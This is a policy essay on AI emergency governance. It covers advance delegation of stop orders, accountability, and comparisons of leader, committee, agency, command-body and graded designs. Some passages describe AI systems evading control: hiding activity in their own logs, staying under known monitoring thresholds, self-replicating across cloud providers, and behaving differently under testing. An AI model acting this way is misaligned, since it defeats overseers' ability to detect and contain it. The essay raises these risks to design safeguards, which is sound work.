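The argument for advance delegation rests on four premises:

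1. Some AI incidents could do serious harm before anyone could find and brief a leader.
2. An official or an automatic mechanism could recognise such an incident from conditions written in advance.
3. A mistaken stop would usually do less harm than waiting.
4. A leader who sets the conditions beforehand keeps control over the decision.

The evidence that a serious AI incident would unfold very quickly is still mostly theoretical. Even the attack on Hugging Face lasted three days. But the market's flash crash unfolded in minutes, and AI agents that control equipment could plausibly cause damage as quickly.

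False alarms are the most obvious objection to letting an official act alone. In the worked example 70% of alarms are false, and the share could easily be higher in a real monitoring system. Narrow orders can rest on weaker evidence, though. If only one alarm in 20 were real and the model's other assumptions stayed the same, it would still make sense to delegate a stop that cost less than about $13 million. Suspending one agent's account might fall under that limit, but withdrawing a model from every hospital would not.

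Manipulated signals are harder to deal with. On 11 September the hijackers switched off the transponders of three aircraft, which removed their identity and altitude from controllers' screens. An AI system with access to its own logs might hide its activity in a similar way, or keep it just below a known threshold. A human attacker might instead fake an alarm to take a hospital's AI service offline. A circuit-breaker that disconnects by default makes this attack easier.

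Requiring two independent signals, such as the developer's logs and the network operator's own substation readings, would help. Keeping exact thresholds confidential and letting a duty officer act on suspicious behaviour that falls short of them would also help. These precautions would be less effective against a very capable system. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

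The third objection is that some measures have effects that cannot be undone. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues for emergency shutdown powers and describes closing data centres as fairly straightforward if the AI system runs only there. Restarting the servers may also be straightforward, but patients could die during the interruption. Officials should therefore need a leader's approval for any shutdown likely to interrupt an essential service, unless people are already dying and the leader cannot be reached.

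Someone also needs the power to lift a stop. *The Law of Stop* finds no legal instrument that specifies who may authorise a system's return to service, or on what evidence. A harmless model might stay switched off for weeks because no official wants to take responsibility for restarting it. Any advance delegation should name the person who can lift the stop, and should make the stop lapse within hours unless the leader confirms it.

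The last objection is that voters elected the leader, not a duty officer or software. A government can partly answer this by asking parliament to approve the conditions for delegation and by permitting only narrow, temporary measures. But leaders can also use delegation to avoid blame. In 2001, Time magazine doubted that a two-star general had the stature to answer for shooting down a plane full of passengers. The leader who gave the permission should have to answer for it, and each automatic rule should have a named official responsible for it.

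Advance delegation works only if the people receiving the permission understand it. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues recommended preset triggers for AI emergency plans, along with regular drills and a hotline staffed by specialists. Officials who had practised would know whether an order to isolate an agent covered its copies, and whom to call if the technicians refused.

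## Accountability for emergency decisions

An official who cuts off an AI agent in an emergency may have to justify the decision months later to a minister, a judge or an inquiry. A president who shuts down every copy of a model should have to do the same, and so should a committee that leaves the model running. "Accountability" covers four different things here, and a government can provide one of them without the others.

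### Four kinds of accountability

A named decider is someone everyone can identify as having made the decision. Reasons and records show what that person knew at the time and why they acted. Outside control lets a legislature or court change or end a measure during the emergency. Consequences come afterwards and might include a lost election, a dismissal, a trial or compensation for people harmed by a mistaken order.

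| | Leader alone | Committee | Official with delegated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named decider | Clear | Blurred, because members share the decision | Clear for the order, less so for the conditions behind it |
| Reasons and records | Often thin | Usually good, but often secret | Good if the official has to keep a log |
| Outside control | Possible, but a leader may resist it | Possible, but the same party may control parliament | Courts can intervene, but parliament may never hear of the order |
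| Consequences | Elections or impeachment | Blame spreads thinly | Easy to dismiss, and easy to make a scapegoat |

When a single leader decides, it may be clear who is responsible even if there is no record of the decision. Investigators of the 11 September 2001 attacks found no documentary evidence of the call in which President Bush supposedly authorised shooting down hijacked aircraft. A meeting of COBR, the UK government's emergency committee, would leave papers and minutes, but an MP who asked who had decided to keep an AI model running might learn only that ministers had agreed on it together. When the decision is delegated, the fault may lie in the conditions set for the person acting. If a duty officer stopped a hospital's AI service because someone else had set the threshold for doing so too low, dismissing the officer would punish the wrong person.

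The letter that took Fable 5 offline had a named decision-maker, Howard Lutnick, but Anthropic says it gave no details of the evidence, and he withdrew it before a court had much time to examine it. In *The White House’s shambolic AI policy*, the cognitive scientist Marcus complained that almost nobody outside a small circle had considered the order before it was issued. He inferred this from the hostile reaction to the order, which is weak evidence of how officials reached their decision. A published record of the decision would have let him check who had considered it.

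### The case for a strong executive

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that a president should have wide discretion in an emergency, and that judges and legislators should mostly defer. They developed their case in the decade after the 11 September attacks. Put simply, they reason as follows:

1. Emergencies are urgent and unfamiliar, so rules written beforehand often fit them badly.
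2. The executive has more information than judges or legislators, acts faster and keeps secrets better.
3. Judges and legislators know this and usually give way in a crisis, whatever the constitution says.
4. When they do intervene, they are likely to cause delay without improving the decision.
5. Elections, public opinion and the need for other people's trust restrain a president better than legal rules do.

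The second premise is weaker for AI than for terrorism, because the developer may know far more than the government. In the Medicare case, for example, Australian officials depended on OpenAI's account. Posner and Vermeule could reply that a president would still hear from the company sooner than a judge would. That is a good reason to let the executive decide in the first hours, but a poor one for the next three months, when the company's engineers would have time to testify.

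Covid tested the third premise. *The Bound Executive* surveyed more than 100 countries' responses in 2020 and found that legislatures, courts and regional governments often did constrain the executive. A pandemic gives them more time to act than a fast AI incident would, so the finding applies more to the later weeks of an emergency than to its first night.

British experience gives the fourth premise some support. Mason (2026), in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State*, reports the legal scholar Clive Walker's view that ministers have never used Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act partly because they wanted to avoid its parliamentary votes and court review. For covid they instead used public health regulations, many of which took effect before Parliament had voted on them. If checks on an AI stop order apply under only one statute, ministers may look for another.

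The fifth premise requires voters to know enough to judge the decision, which they can't do if the evidence is classified. An American president in a second term cannot run again anyway. Posner and Vermeule answer that presidents need people to believe them, so they have a reason to bring in members of the other party or independent experts. Some presidents would do this, but one with weak evidence would have a stronger reason to keep it secret.

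### Separating the declaration from the powers

The political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino see a different model in the dictatorship of the Roman Republic. When the city was in danger, the Senate could advise the consuls, Rome's two chief magistrates, to appoint a dictator. One consul then named someone else to take command for at most six months. The dictator's job was to restore the existing order, not to write a new constitution.

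Anyone who gains power from an emergency has a reason to declare one and prolong it, so one office should declare the emergency and another should use the powers. An office that gains nothing from the declaration can judge the danger more fairly. A fixed term means that nobody has to force out the person holding the powers.

Historians and political theorists disagree about how well Rome illustrates this. *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* calls the dictatorship "widely cited but ill understood" and stresses that informal constraints matter alongside formal ones. The New Rambler Review's *The Safety of the People Is the Supreme Law* discusses the historian Benjamin Straumann's view that the office remained subject to constitutional law. The six-month limit worked while ambitious men were willing to obey it, but Sulla and later Julius Caesar held the dictatorship without that limit.

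Separating the power to declare an emergency from the power to act on it can also fail. If a prime minister's party controls parliament, parliament may declare whatever emergency the prime minister wants. In a fast AI incident, there may be no time for the declaring body to meet. One compromise is to let a minister act first and require someone else's approval within days.

Ackerman (2004), an American constitutional scholar, starts from this compromise but worries more about how emergencies end. He distinguishes an invasion or coup, which threatens the state's survival, from a terrorist attack that kills many people but leaves the government standing. After such an attack, he thinks, the greater long-term danger is that leaders will keep the powers they took to reassure a frightened public. Most plausible AI incidents are closer to the terrorist attack. A rogue agent could black out half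 a country without replacing its government, although a permanent loss of control might be different.

Ackerman's solution is a "supermajoritarian escalator". In the version published in The American Prospect, a president could declare an emergency alone for only a week or two. Extending it for two months would then require a simple majority in both houses of Congress. The next two months would require 60%, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. After about six and a half months, 21 of the 100 senators could therefore end the emergency by refusing to extend it. The emergency would also end if Congress did nothing, whereas current American law lets the president prolong it in that case.

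Requiring a rising majority to extend emergency powers could let a small minority demand unrelated concessions. But the government has six months to ask for an ordinary law, and should do so if copies of a dangerous model are still circulating by then. Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, thought that the rule might well end emergencies on time, but pointed out that it doesn't settle which powers the government should have meanwhile. This matters a great deal for AI, because a government could close every data centre in the country within two weeks. The rule would therefore need to be combined with limits on the orders themselves.

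Ackerman also considers whether detailed emergency rules might encourage officials to use them in moderate crises. The alternative is to trust judges to correct abuses later, as Americans eventually did after the wartime internment of people of Japanese descent. He fears that frequent attacks would leave no calm period for such corrections. AI incidents were frequent in 2026, but few came close to a national emergency. On that evidence, a government should be slower to declare an emergency than to investigate an incident.

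### What comparisons between countries have found

Few constitutions follow either design closely. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) examined 351 past and present constitutions and used 31 variables to sort them into six families. Among constitutions with emergency provisions, the share that let the head of state declare an emergency rose from 59% in 1950 to 81% in 2017. The share requiring someone else's approval rose more slowly, from 44% to 56%. Only 36% limited the length of an emergency and required the legislature to approve any extension, up from 19% in 1979.

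These figures cover constitutional texts but not ordinary statutes, such as Britain's Civil Contingencies Act and America's National Emergencies Act. They also count formal powers, so a ceremonial head of state who signs on a prime minister's advice can look like the person who decides.

The two economists also studied whether stronger emergency powers save lives. They chose natural disasters because a government cannot cause an earthquake to gain more power. Their data covered up to 122 countries and 1,511 observations from 1990 to 2011. They compared deaths across countries using regressions that controlled for the number of people affected, income, population, type of government and other factors.

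More people died where the constitution gave the executive greater powers, and the power to suspend rights accounted for most of the association. The ease of declaring an emergency made no significant difference overall, but seemed to matter in sudden disasters such as earthquakes and floods. The estimates implied that 15% of the people affected by such disasters died in countries where declaring an emergency was particularly easy. That looks too high to take literally, because even the 2010 Haiti earthquake killed about 6% of those affected, according to commonly cited figures.

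The study's results were much the same whether or not a government declared an emergency, so something about these countries other than the powers themselves may explain the deaths. Governments that write themselves broad powers might also be bad at enforcing building codes, for instance. Although the study doesn't prove that emergency powers kill people, it makes it harder to assume that giving a leader more power will improve the response. The same caution seems sensible for AI.

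### Canada's nine-day emergency

Canada applied several kinds of accountability to one emergency decision. In early 2022, protesters against covid rules blocked border crossings and filled central Ottawa with trucks. On 14 February the Governor General, who represents the monarch, accepted Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's recommendation to declare a public order emergency. This was the first use of the Emergencies Act since it passed in 1988, according to JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026). The government banned certain protests and ordered banks to freeze the accounts of people involved. The House of Commons approved the declaration a week later. Trudeau revoked it on 23 February, while the Senate was still debating it.

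The Act requires an inquiry after every declared emergency. The judge Paul Rouleau heard from the prime minister, other ministers, police and protesters. In February 2023 he reluctantly concluded that the government had met the legal threshold, and accepted that reasonable people could disagree. The government had shown him some confidential cabinet papers but withheld the legal advice it had relied on. The inquiry could therefore establish much of what ministers knew, but not exactly why they believed they were acting lawfully.

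The courts reached the opposite conclusion. A Federal Court judge ruled in January 2024 that the declaration was unreasonable. The Federal Court of Appeal (2026) dismissed the government's appeal on 16 January 2026, finding that ministers had not shown reasonable grounds to believe that a national emergency existed or that existing laws could not deal with it. It also found that the measures breached freedom of expression and the protection against unreasonable searches. Global News reported that day that it was unclear whether the government would seek to appeal to the Supreme Court.

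The appeal judges were unanimous. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) contrasts their ruling with the deference that common law courts have normally shown to emergency declarations. The ruling gives future ministers a clearer limit, but the first judgment took almost two years and the appeal took another two, for an emergency that had lasted nine days.

Part of the ruling concerned banks, which had to disclose property if they had "reason to believe" that it belonged to someone the order covered. The order required no warrant or specific procedure. A government tracing copies of a dangerous model might give cloud companies a similar instruction about their customers. A Canadian court would probably want the government to specify which records the companies must search, and to involve a judge where there was time.

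### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea's parliament ended an emergency much faster. At about 10.30 pm on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television, accusing the opposition of paralysing the government. A military decree banned all political activity, including parliament's, and troops entered the parliament building. But Article 77 of the constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all members of parliament demand it.

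Some members of parliament climbed fences to get in while staff barricaded doors against the soldiers. Shortly after 1 am, 190 of the 300 members were present, and all of them voted to end martial law. Yoon announced at about 4.30 am that he would comply. Parliament impeached him on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection.

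Yoon was identified as the person who made the decision and faced severe consequences, but the records were poor. The Constitutional Court found that he had met ministers for only about five minutes before the declaration and that they had not properly deliberated. Parliament's control worked because members could end the emergency without waiting for a court or proving that Yoon was acting in bad faith, and he could not veto their decision.

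The vote to lift Yoon's martial law could still easily have failed. It helped that the opposition already held a majority, though 18 members of Yoon's own party also joined the vote, and that some soldiers were reluctant to use force. Phones and the internet also kept working, so members knew where to go and the public could follow events live. An emergency order that cut networks to contain an AI system might prevent this kind of vote. Any such order should therefore leave parliament a way to communicate and meet, even if the rest of the capital loses its connection.

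### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Korean politicians could judge whether anti-state forces had overrun the country. They would find it harder to judge a minister's claim that an AI model had learned to break into banks. The government might have good reason to keep the proof secret, since a full transcript could teach criminals how to repeat the attack. A judge would then have to hear a challenge to the emergency order when one side could not see the evidence.

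British courts already handle secret intelligence with special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the closed evidence and argue for the excluded party. They generally cannot discuss that evidence with the party. In an AI case, the advocates would also need an engineer with clearance, because a lawyer might not notice that a frightening result came from an unrealistic test.

After an AI incident, unlike most emergencies, independent testers can run the system again if someone has preserved the exact version of the model, its instructions and its logs. The test could reveal whether a government had greatly exaggerated an ability or a company had hidden one. It would not settle everything, because outputs vary and models can behave differently when tested. A copy held outside the company would be safer from tampering, but would give thieves a second place to steal the weights.

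Companies that supply evidence about an incident may have a stake in what it shows. A developer under investigation supplies the logs and the engineers who explain them, and may face lawsuits over what they show. A rival may benefit from evidence against the developer. For example, another American company first warned officials about Fable 5, and such a warning can be correct and still serve the company's commercial interests. Officials should record who supplied each piece of evidence and what that company stood to gain, then have someone independent check the evidence the decision depends on.

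### Heath's criticism of the June 2026 order

Secrecy is also a concern before any incident occurs. In Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026), the legal scholar Heath argues that Trump's voluntary framework for reviewing new models avoids the usual ways of holding a government to account. The NSA's process for choosing models is classified. Trump's order gives selected "trusted partners" early access to a model, but does not define these partners or limit how long early access can last. Treasury and other agencies write the rules with AI developers, and the order mentions no other group.

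Heath fears that the White House and a few large companies could use this arrangement to control access to advanced AI indefinitely, with little scrutiny from Congress, the public or the courts. His concern has some support on the political right. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach* praises the order for rejecting licences but expresses unease about the government's role in selecting trusted partners.

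The best defense of the order is that it compels nobody, as Heath acknowledges, and that the government needs to learn how to test these models before Congress can write a sensible law. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the planned government benchmark as a foundation for a future mandatory system. Keeping the test questions secret is also reasonable, because developers could otherwise train a model to pass the test.

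This answers the objection to secret tests better than the objection to secret partners. The government could publish how it chooses partners and when their privileged access ends without revealing any test questions. The word "voluntary" is also less reassuring when a company hopes for government contracts or has just seen how a government letter affected Fable 5. Heath's prediction of indefinite control is speculative, and he accepts that the order may come to nothing.

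Congress could replace some of this discretion with law. The National Law Review's *Tug of War* (2026) describes a June 2026 House draft that would require large developers to report serious incidents and submit to independent audits. The draft would also protect whistleblowers, which could be especially valuable when both the company and the government want to keep an incident quiet.

### Could emergency control of AI keep a leader in power?

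A leader who controls which AI systems may run could use an emergency to favour allies. The government might close a model that journalists and opposition parties use while keeping a better one for itself, or justify demanding user records by claiming to be looking for a rogue AI agent. AI systems might also eventually do surveillance and security work that now needs thousands of people. Yoon depended on soldiers who could hesitate, an obstacle he would not have faced with software that reliably obeyed him.

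The evidence from other emergencies is worrying but indirect. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and estimated that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency, though countries already in trouble may declare more emergencies. Mason cites a study of 115 conflicts by Efraim Benmelech and Joao Monteiro, who found that wars typically reduce a country's score on a democracy index by 13%, with the decline lasting up to a decade. They stress that the outcome depends on political constraints. A war is also a much greater shock than most AI incidents.

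Posner and Vermeule think that Americans worry too much about dictatorship, because rich, well-educated democracies rarely collapse into one. Yoon's failure in South Korea supports their view, but his attempt shows that a president of a rich democracy may still try. An official's power to order a model stopped in an emergency should therefore not include the right to operate it, read its users' conversations or decide which competitor may replace it.

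### Time limits, votes, courts and inquiries

A sunset clause ends a measure without anyone having to take responsibility for ending it, but it is a weak limit if the person using the power can also renew it. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. France gave the decision to parliament, which voted six times to extend the state of emergency declared after the November 2015 Paris attacks, so that it lasted nearly two years. Parliament then put some of the powers into ordinary law, which no sunset clause in the original emergency could have prevented. In an AI incident, a measure could also end too soon. A stop order could lapse overnight while copies of an AI agent were still active, so someone must be on duty to renew it.

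Legislative approval gives a measure public support and forces ministers to explain it. It works best when the measure ends unless legislators vote to continue it, or when they can end it without the leader's consent, as in South Korea. In the United States, the president can veto a resolution ending an emergency, and needs the support of just over a third of either house to prevent an override. Legislators are also poorly placed to judge whether an AI agent has copied itself, and a leader's own party may approve almost anything in the first week.

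A court can protect a company or user whom the majority dislikes. Judges are best placed to decide whether a law allows a particular order at all, as the US Supreme Court did when it rejected emergency tariffs. They can suspend an order within hours if the evidence is clear, but they need longer when technical evidence is disputed. If a company has to obey in the meantime, as under California's proposal, it can receive compensation if it wins, but hospitals may already have spent weeks without the model.

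Courts also tend to examine what a government did, because an order gives someone something to challenge, whereas a mandatory inquiry can examine what the government failed to do. Britain's Covid-19 Inquiry made delay one of its main criticisms, but no law had required Boris Johnson to set it up. Canada's Act requires the government to start an inquiry within 60 days of the emergency's end, and the report must reach Parliament within 360. The inquiry cannot cancel an order or force ministers to follow its advice, but a fixed deadline makes it harder for them to wait until people lose interest.

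The Canadian rule requires an inquiry only after a government declares an emergency. If ministers let a rogue AI agent disrupt the power supply for a week without declaring one, they would face no compulsory inquiry. A law for AI incidents should require an inquiry once the harm passes a set level, whether or not a government has declared an emergency, and should require the developer to preserve its logs from the first day.

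## Design options compared on three scenarios

An inquiry will struggle to establish who failed to act if nobody was responsible for acting. Governments could assign that responsibility in many ways, but most arrangements resemble one of five designs. To keep the comparison fair, this section assumes that under every design the government has the same legal powers over domestic companies, receives the same reports from developers and has no power over servers abroad.

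### Five designs

| Design | Who declares an emergency | Who gives the orders | Who reviews them | If the decider is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader with advisers | The president or prime minister | The same person | Parliament and the courts, afterwards | Nobody acts until a legal deputy takes over |
| Ministerial committee | The committee, by agreement | The minister who holds the relevant power | The full cabinet, then parliament and the courts | Another minister takes the chair or signs |
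| Lead department or agency | Its head, applying a test set in law | The same person | The courts, and a minister if the head is an official | The deputy head acts |
| Standing command body | Its commander | The commander on duty, using any measure the law allows | A minister within 24 hours, then parliament | The next officer on the roster acts |
| Graded system | A duty officer declares an alert, and only the leader declares an emergency | The officer orders cheap, reversible steps; the leader orders drastic ones | The leader within hours for the officer's steps; parliament within days for the leader's | The officer's steps stay in force, and a named minister decides the rest |

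An American president advised by the National Security Council is close to the leader design, and COBR is close to the committee. Ted Lieu's bill would create something like a lead agency by letting the homeland security secretary order a model stopped without asking the president. Air defence commands are standing bodies, with officers on watch at all hours. American trading halts are a graded system.

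A standing commander could close every data centre in the country without asking anyone, a power the duty officer in a graded system would not have. The duty officer could work in an existing agency and would not need a new headquarters.

### An intrusion found weeks later

Suppose a developer reports that one of its AI agents entered a tax agency's website seven weeks ago and copied some files. The agent has stopped, but the flaw it used is still open. This is much like the Medicare case. Someone has to close the flaw, preserve the developer's logs and find out whether the agent visited other government sites.

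None of this requires a president. Putting the leader in charge would cause delay, and the leader might be tempted to play down an embarrassing breach or use it against a company that had fallen out of favour. A ministerial committee could ask every department to check its own websites, but an official could do that by email.

A lead agency is well suited to this work if it can demand the logs and has people who understand them. In *Who Is in Charge of Cyber Incidence Response in the Homeland?*, Ihme, Boling and colleagues (2025) argue that the lack of a lead agency has weakened the American response to cyberattacks. Their cases are the SolarWinds hack and the attacks on the fuel company Colonial Pipeline and the health payments firm Change Healthcare. All three had human attackers, but finding someone to coordinate the response would be a similar problem if the attacker were an AI agent.

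However, the lead agency should not be the one that suffered the intrusion. Services Australia rated its own incident as low-impact and did not think to involve the national AI Safety Institute until a minister's office asked.

A standing command body would read the developer's message at once, but it would be expensive to staff one just for that. In a graded system, the duty officer would have the website taken offline and the logs preserved, then tell the leader's office because the case was unusual, but the leader would not have to do anything.

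### Agents that spread within hours

The next scenario is much less like anything that happened in 2026. At 2 am a cloud company finds 100 unauthorised copies of an agent, spread across several providers in four countries, and the number is doubling every hour. The waiting times below are invented, but they give a rough idea of how long each design might take in this scenario.

| Design | Wait for a first order | Copies by then |
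|---|---|---|
| Standing command body | 15 minutes | 119 |
| Graded system | 15 minutes | 119 |
| Lead agency | 1 hour | 200 |
| Leader with advisers | 2 hours | 400 |
| Ministerial committee | 3 hours | 800 |

A prime minister who answers the phone at 2.10 am could outperform the lead agency, so the ranking depends on the people as well as the design. But a system is unreliable if it works only when one particular person is awake.

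Even the quickest order would reach only the copies on domestic servers. Suppose these are 40% of the total, and the order removes them all and keeps them out. If the other 60% keep doubling every hour, the total returns to its previous level in about 44 minutes. The order's main benefit would be giving other governments that much time to act.

Someone therefore has to call the other three countries while technicians are still cutting off accounts at home. A duty officer or standing commander can send the technical details to a counterpart abroad. But if a foreign government hesitates to disconnect one of its own companies, a call from the president or prime minister will carry more weight. The graded system handles this well because the officer can act at home while the leader is on the phone. The leader design could also work if the law let someone else sign the domestic order, but that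 would make it partly a graded system.

The standing commander's one advantage over the duty officer is the power to close a whole region of cloud servers without waiting for the leader or the named minister, which matters if the agent opens new accounts faster than anyone can suspend them. But a commander who uses that power may take down hospitals' records system and then learn that the copies belonged to a security company running a badly labelled test.

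### A model that may or may not be failing

In the third scenario, eleven hospitals report that a widely used model has suggested wrong drug doses. Two power companies say the same model's demand forecasts have become inaccurate. The developer blames the software that its customers built around the model. Government testers cannot reproduce either fault, and hundreds of other hospitals report no trouble.

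In this scenario, a fast decision could easily be a bad one. The ministerial committee does better than in the previous scenario because the health and energy ministers can explain what hospitals and the grid would lose without the model. But its members may also be comfortable asking for more tests and meeting again the next day, since no one member would be to blame if a patient died overnight.

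A leader could settle the dispute in one meeting, but the decision would depend heavily on which advisers were in the room. A lead agency would know its own field well but know little about the other. A health regulator might withdraw the model to protect patients without realising that a power company was using it to balance supply. If the energy regulator then ordered that the model be kept running, the developer would have two contradictory orders.

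The standing command body could have its own engineers examine the model, which would help. But people would blame its commander for deaths the model caused, and probably blame the commander less for operations that hospitals postponed because the model was unavailable. That gives the commander a reason to stop the model too readily.

In a graded system, the duty officer could require a clinician to check every dose and power company staff to approve each forecast before the company acts on it. The officer could also order the developer to preserve the exact version of the model in use. The leader would decide whether to withdraw the model altogether, and should hear from both ministers first.

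The hard part is writing the list of reversible steps. Suspending the model for an hour might be harmless in a hospital's billing office and dangerous in intensive care. The list therefore has to specify where each step applies, and somebody has to update it as hospitals find new uses for the model.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Intrusion found late | Agents spreading in hours | Disputed failures |
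|---|---|---|---|
| Leader with advisers | Poor: adds delay and politics | Fair: slow to start, but able to call other leaders | Fair: can settle the dispute, on filtered advice |
| Ministerial committee | Fair: more than the case needs | Poor: likely to meet too late | Good: hears from both sectors, if it decides |
| Lead agency | Good, unless the agency was the victim | Fair: quick at home, weaker abroad | Poor: sees only part of the damage |
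| Standing command body | Fair: quick but expensive | Good, unless the alarm is false | Fair: has engineers, but may stop too readily |
| Graded system | Good: an officer can handle it | Good, if someone can approve the next step | Good, if the list protects essential services |

These ratings are judgements about invented cases, and other scenarios would produce different ratings. For example, the graded system would rate worse in an incident that needed a drastic order in the first five minutes.

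The four qualities that matter most don't always go together.

| Design | Speed | Quality of information | Resistance to abuse | Clarity about who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader with advisers | Varies with one person's availability | Broad, but filtered | Weak | High |
| Ministerial committee | Slow | Broad | Fair, because colleagues can object | Low |
| Lead agency | Fast in its own field | Deep but narrow | Fair, because the law limits its purpose | High |
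| Standing command body | Fastest | Deep, if it can keep good engineers | Weak without outside limits | High for the order, lower for the mandate |
| Graded system | Fast for small steps | Improves as the stakes rise | Good for drastic steps, weaker for small ones | High, if a log records each step |

A standing command body would be tempting to abuse because it would combine technical skill and wide powers with few emergencies to handle. Its commander might treat ordinary misconduct by AI companies as an emergency, partly to justify the budget. A ministerial committee is harder to abuse, but only while its members are willing to disagree with the prime minister who appointed them.

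In a graded system, an officer could split one drastic measure into a series of small ones. Suspending 200 hospital accounts one at a time has much the same effect as withdrawing the model from hospitals. The rules should therefore limit the combined effect of an officer's orders, and each order should expire automatically after a set time. With those limits, the graded system looks like the best general choice of the five. It is also the most complicated, and people who have never practised it could waste the first hour arguing over which grade applies.

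### What exercises have tested

Governments and researchers have begun to rehearse AI emergencies, but no government appears to have published an exercise designed to test who takes command. The closest evidence comes from three table-top exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which RAND Europe ran with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

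Each session had 15 to 20 officials playing members of a cabinet. In the first round, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second, a rival model with similar abilities and few safeguards became available for anyone to download. The government could pressure the company behind FlowGPT, but this did not help against the rival model.

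The officials had not agreed beforehand on what would turn a run of cyberattacks into a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also depended on what the developer chose to tell them about its model. Because the government in the scenario had publicly supported the company, restricting FlowGPT meant admitting a mistake. A real cabinet would find this harder than officials in a one-day exercise.

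This evidence supports the suspicion that ministerial committees are slow to start, and suggests that agreed thresholds would help. It can't show whether a lead agency or a duty officer would have done better, because every session used a cabinet.

An American exercise from RAND comes closer to the leader design. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council. The committee is made up of the president's most senior security officials and usually meets without the president. The participants' task was to recommend a response. The exercise did not cover the step that matters most for this comparison, in which a president accepts or rejects the advice.

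The US government's own exercises concentrated on companies. CISA held its first exercise with AI developers in June 2024, at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), CISA did not disclose the simulated incident, which is normal for such events. A second exercise tested a draft playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* gives the aims as exploring how to share information and examining how companies respond. Both are worth practising, but a company could practise them without learning which official has the authority to tell it to stop.

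Britain could run a better test under a rule it already has. The UK government's *Government Cyber Security Policy* requires lead departments to exercise their cyber incident response plans at least once a year. One of those exercises could simulate an AI agent disrupting two sectors at once, with the prime minister out of contact for the first hour. The organisers would record who claimed to be in charge, who was willing to sign an order and whether the lawyers agreed that the person had the power to sign it.

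### What the main proposals recommend

Three American proposals for AI emergency preparedness assign responsibility differently. In the earliest, Wasil and colleagues (2024) propose an AI emergency preparedness office. Its staff would forecast dangerous capabilities, write response plans and coordinate other agencies. In an emergency, they would alert the president and national security advisers directly. The plans would include flowcharts and contact details for people at AI companies and computing providers.

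If a model seems about to escape control, Wasil and colleagues want the government to halt its development within 48 hours, secure its weights and bring AI and security experts together. They expect the president and senior advisers to decide what happens after that, so their plan is in effect the leader design with much better advisers. They don't specify which official would order the halt or under what law, the points most likely to cause delay.

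The model for this office was the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which Congress created after covid. *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, Wasil's article in Georgetown Security Studies Review, identifies the features worth copying. The pandemic office is part of the president's Executive Office, serves as the principal adviser on pandemics, helps clarify which agency does what, and takes part in drills. An equivalent for AI could have told Donald Trump in July 2026 what was known about the Hugging Face attack and which agencies were already working on it.

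Wasil also explains the limits of the comparison. Scientists understand pathogens much better than they understand advanced AI models. Dangerous biological research takes place in regulated facilities, while private companies develop the most powerful AI. Pandemics also resemble one another more than AI emergencies do, since an AI emergency could involve a terrorist, a foreign government or a model acting on its own.

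Creating an office by statute doesn't ensure that an administration will staff it. The pandemic office had a basis in law, but according to press reports the Trump administration left it almost empty in 2025. If an office only advises, the president would also still need a legal power to act against the company.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), instead recommends combining a lead agency for expertise with a committee for coordination. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would be the lead federal agency on AI risks. A working group under the White House science office and the National Security Council would coordinate policy, prepare contingency plans and report regularly to Congress.

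Having two bodies makes it less likely that the engineers' advice will be overlooked in the White House, and the reports give Congress a regular chance to ask questions. But the working group would have two heads, which is a problem if they disagree when a decision is urgent. CAISI would also need a much bigger budget. CNAS calls for sufficient funding and for a plan to make information sharing compulsory if voluntary arrangements fall short. Its recommendations do not include giving CAISI the power to order a model stopped.

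The federal government had made little progress by May 2026. In *AI Incident Management*, a presentation that month from the Commerce Department's standards agency, Raunak and Cihon (2026) were still "sketching the problem space" and working on how to fit AI into the incident response procedures that agencies and companies already use.

RAND's 2025 study of loss of control is the least specific about government. Somani and colleagues ask developers to write and practise their own procedures for escalating a problem. They want governments to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, track large computing resources, and consider mandatory reporting. These steps would help under any of the five designs, but they don't settle who in government would decide, partly because the study addresses governments with different constitutions.

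All three proposals recommend exercises and better information from developers. They differ mainly over who should hold the expertise: an office beside the president for Wasil and colleagues, a technical agency for CNAS, and chiefly the developers themselves for Somani and colleagues. None recommends a standing command body with its own power to shut systems down. Wasil and colleagues come closest to a graded system, since they want preset triggers and clearer delegation to agencies, but they don't specify which steps an agency could take alone.

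### How many countries are ready

At least 10 of the 24 countries in a November 2026 survey have an emergency plan that covers AI and some evidence that the government can carry it out. The 24 include the United States, China, Britain, France, India and South Korea. The figure comes from *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation backed by the Chinese government. Academics from Beijing and the University of Cambridge led the work.

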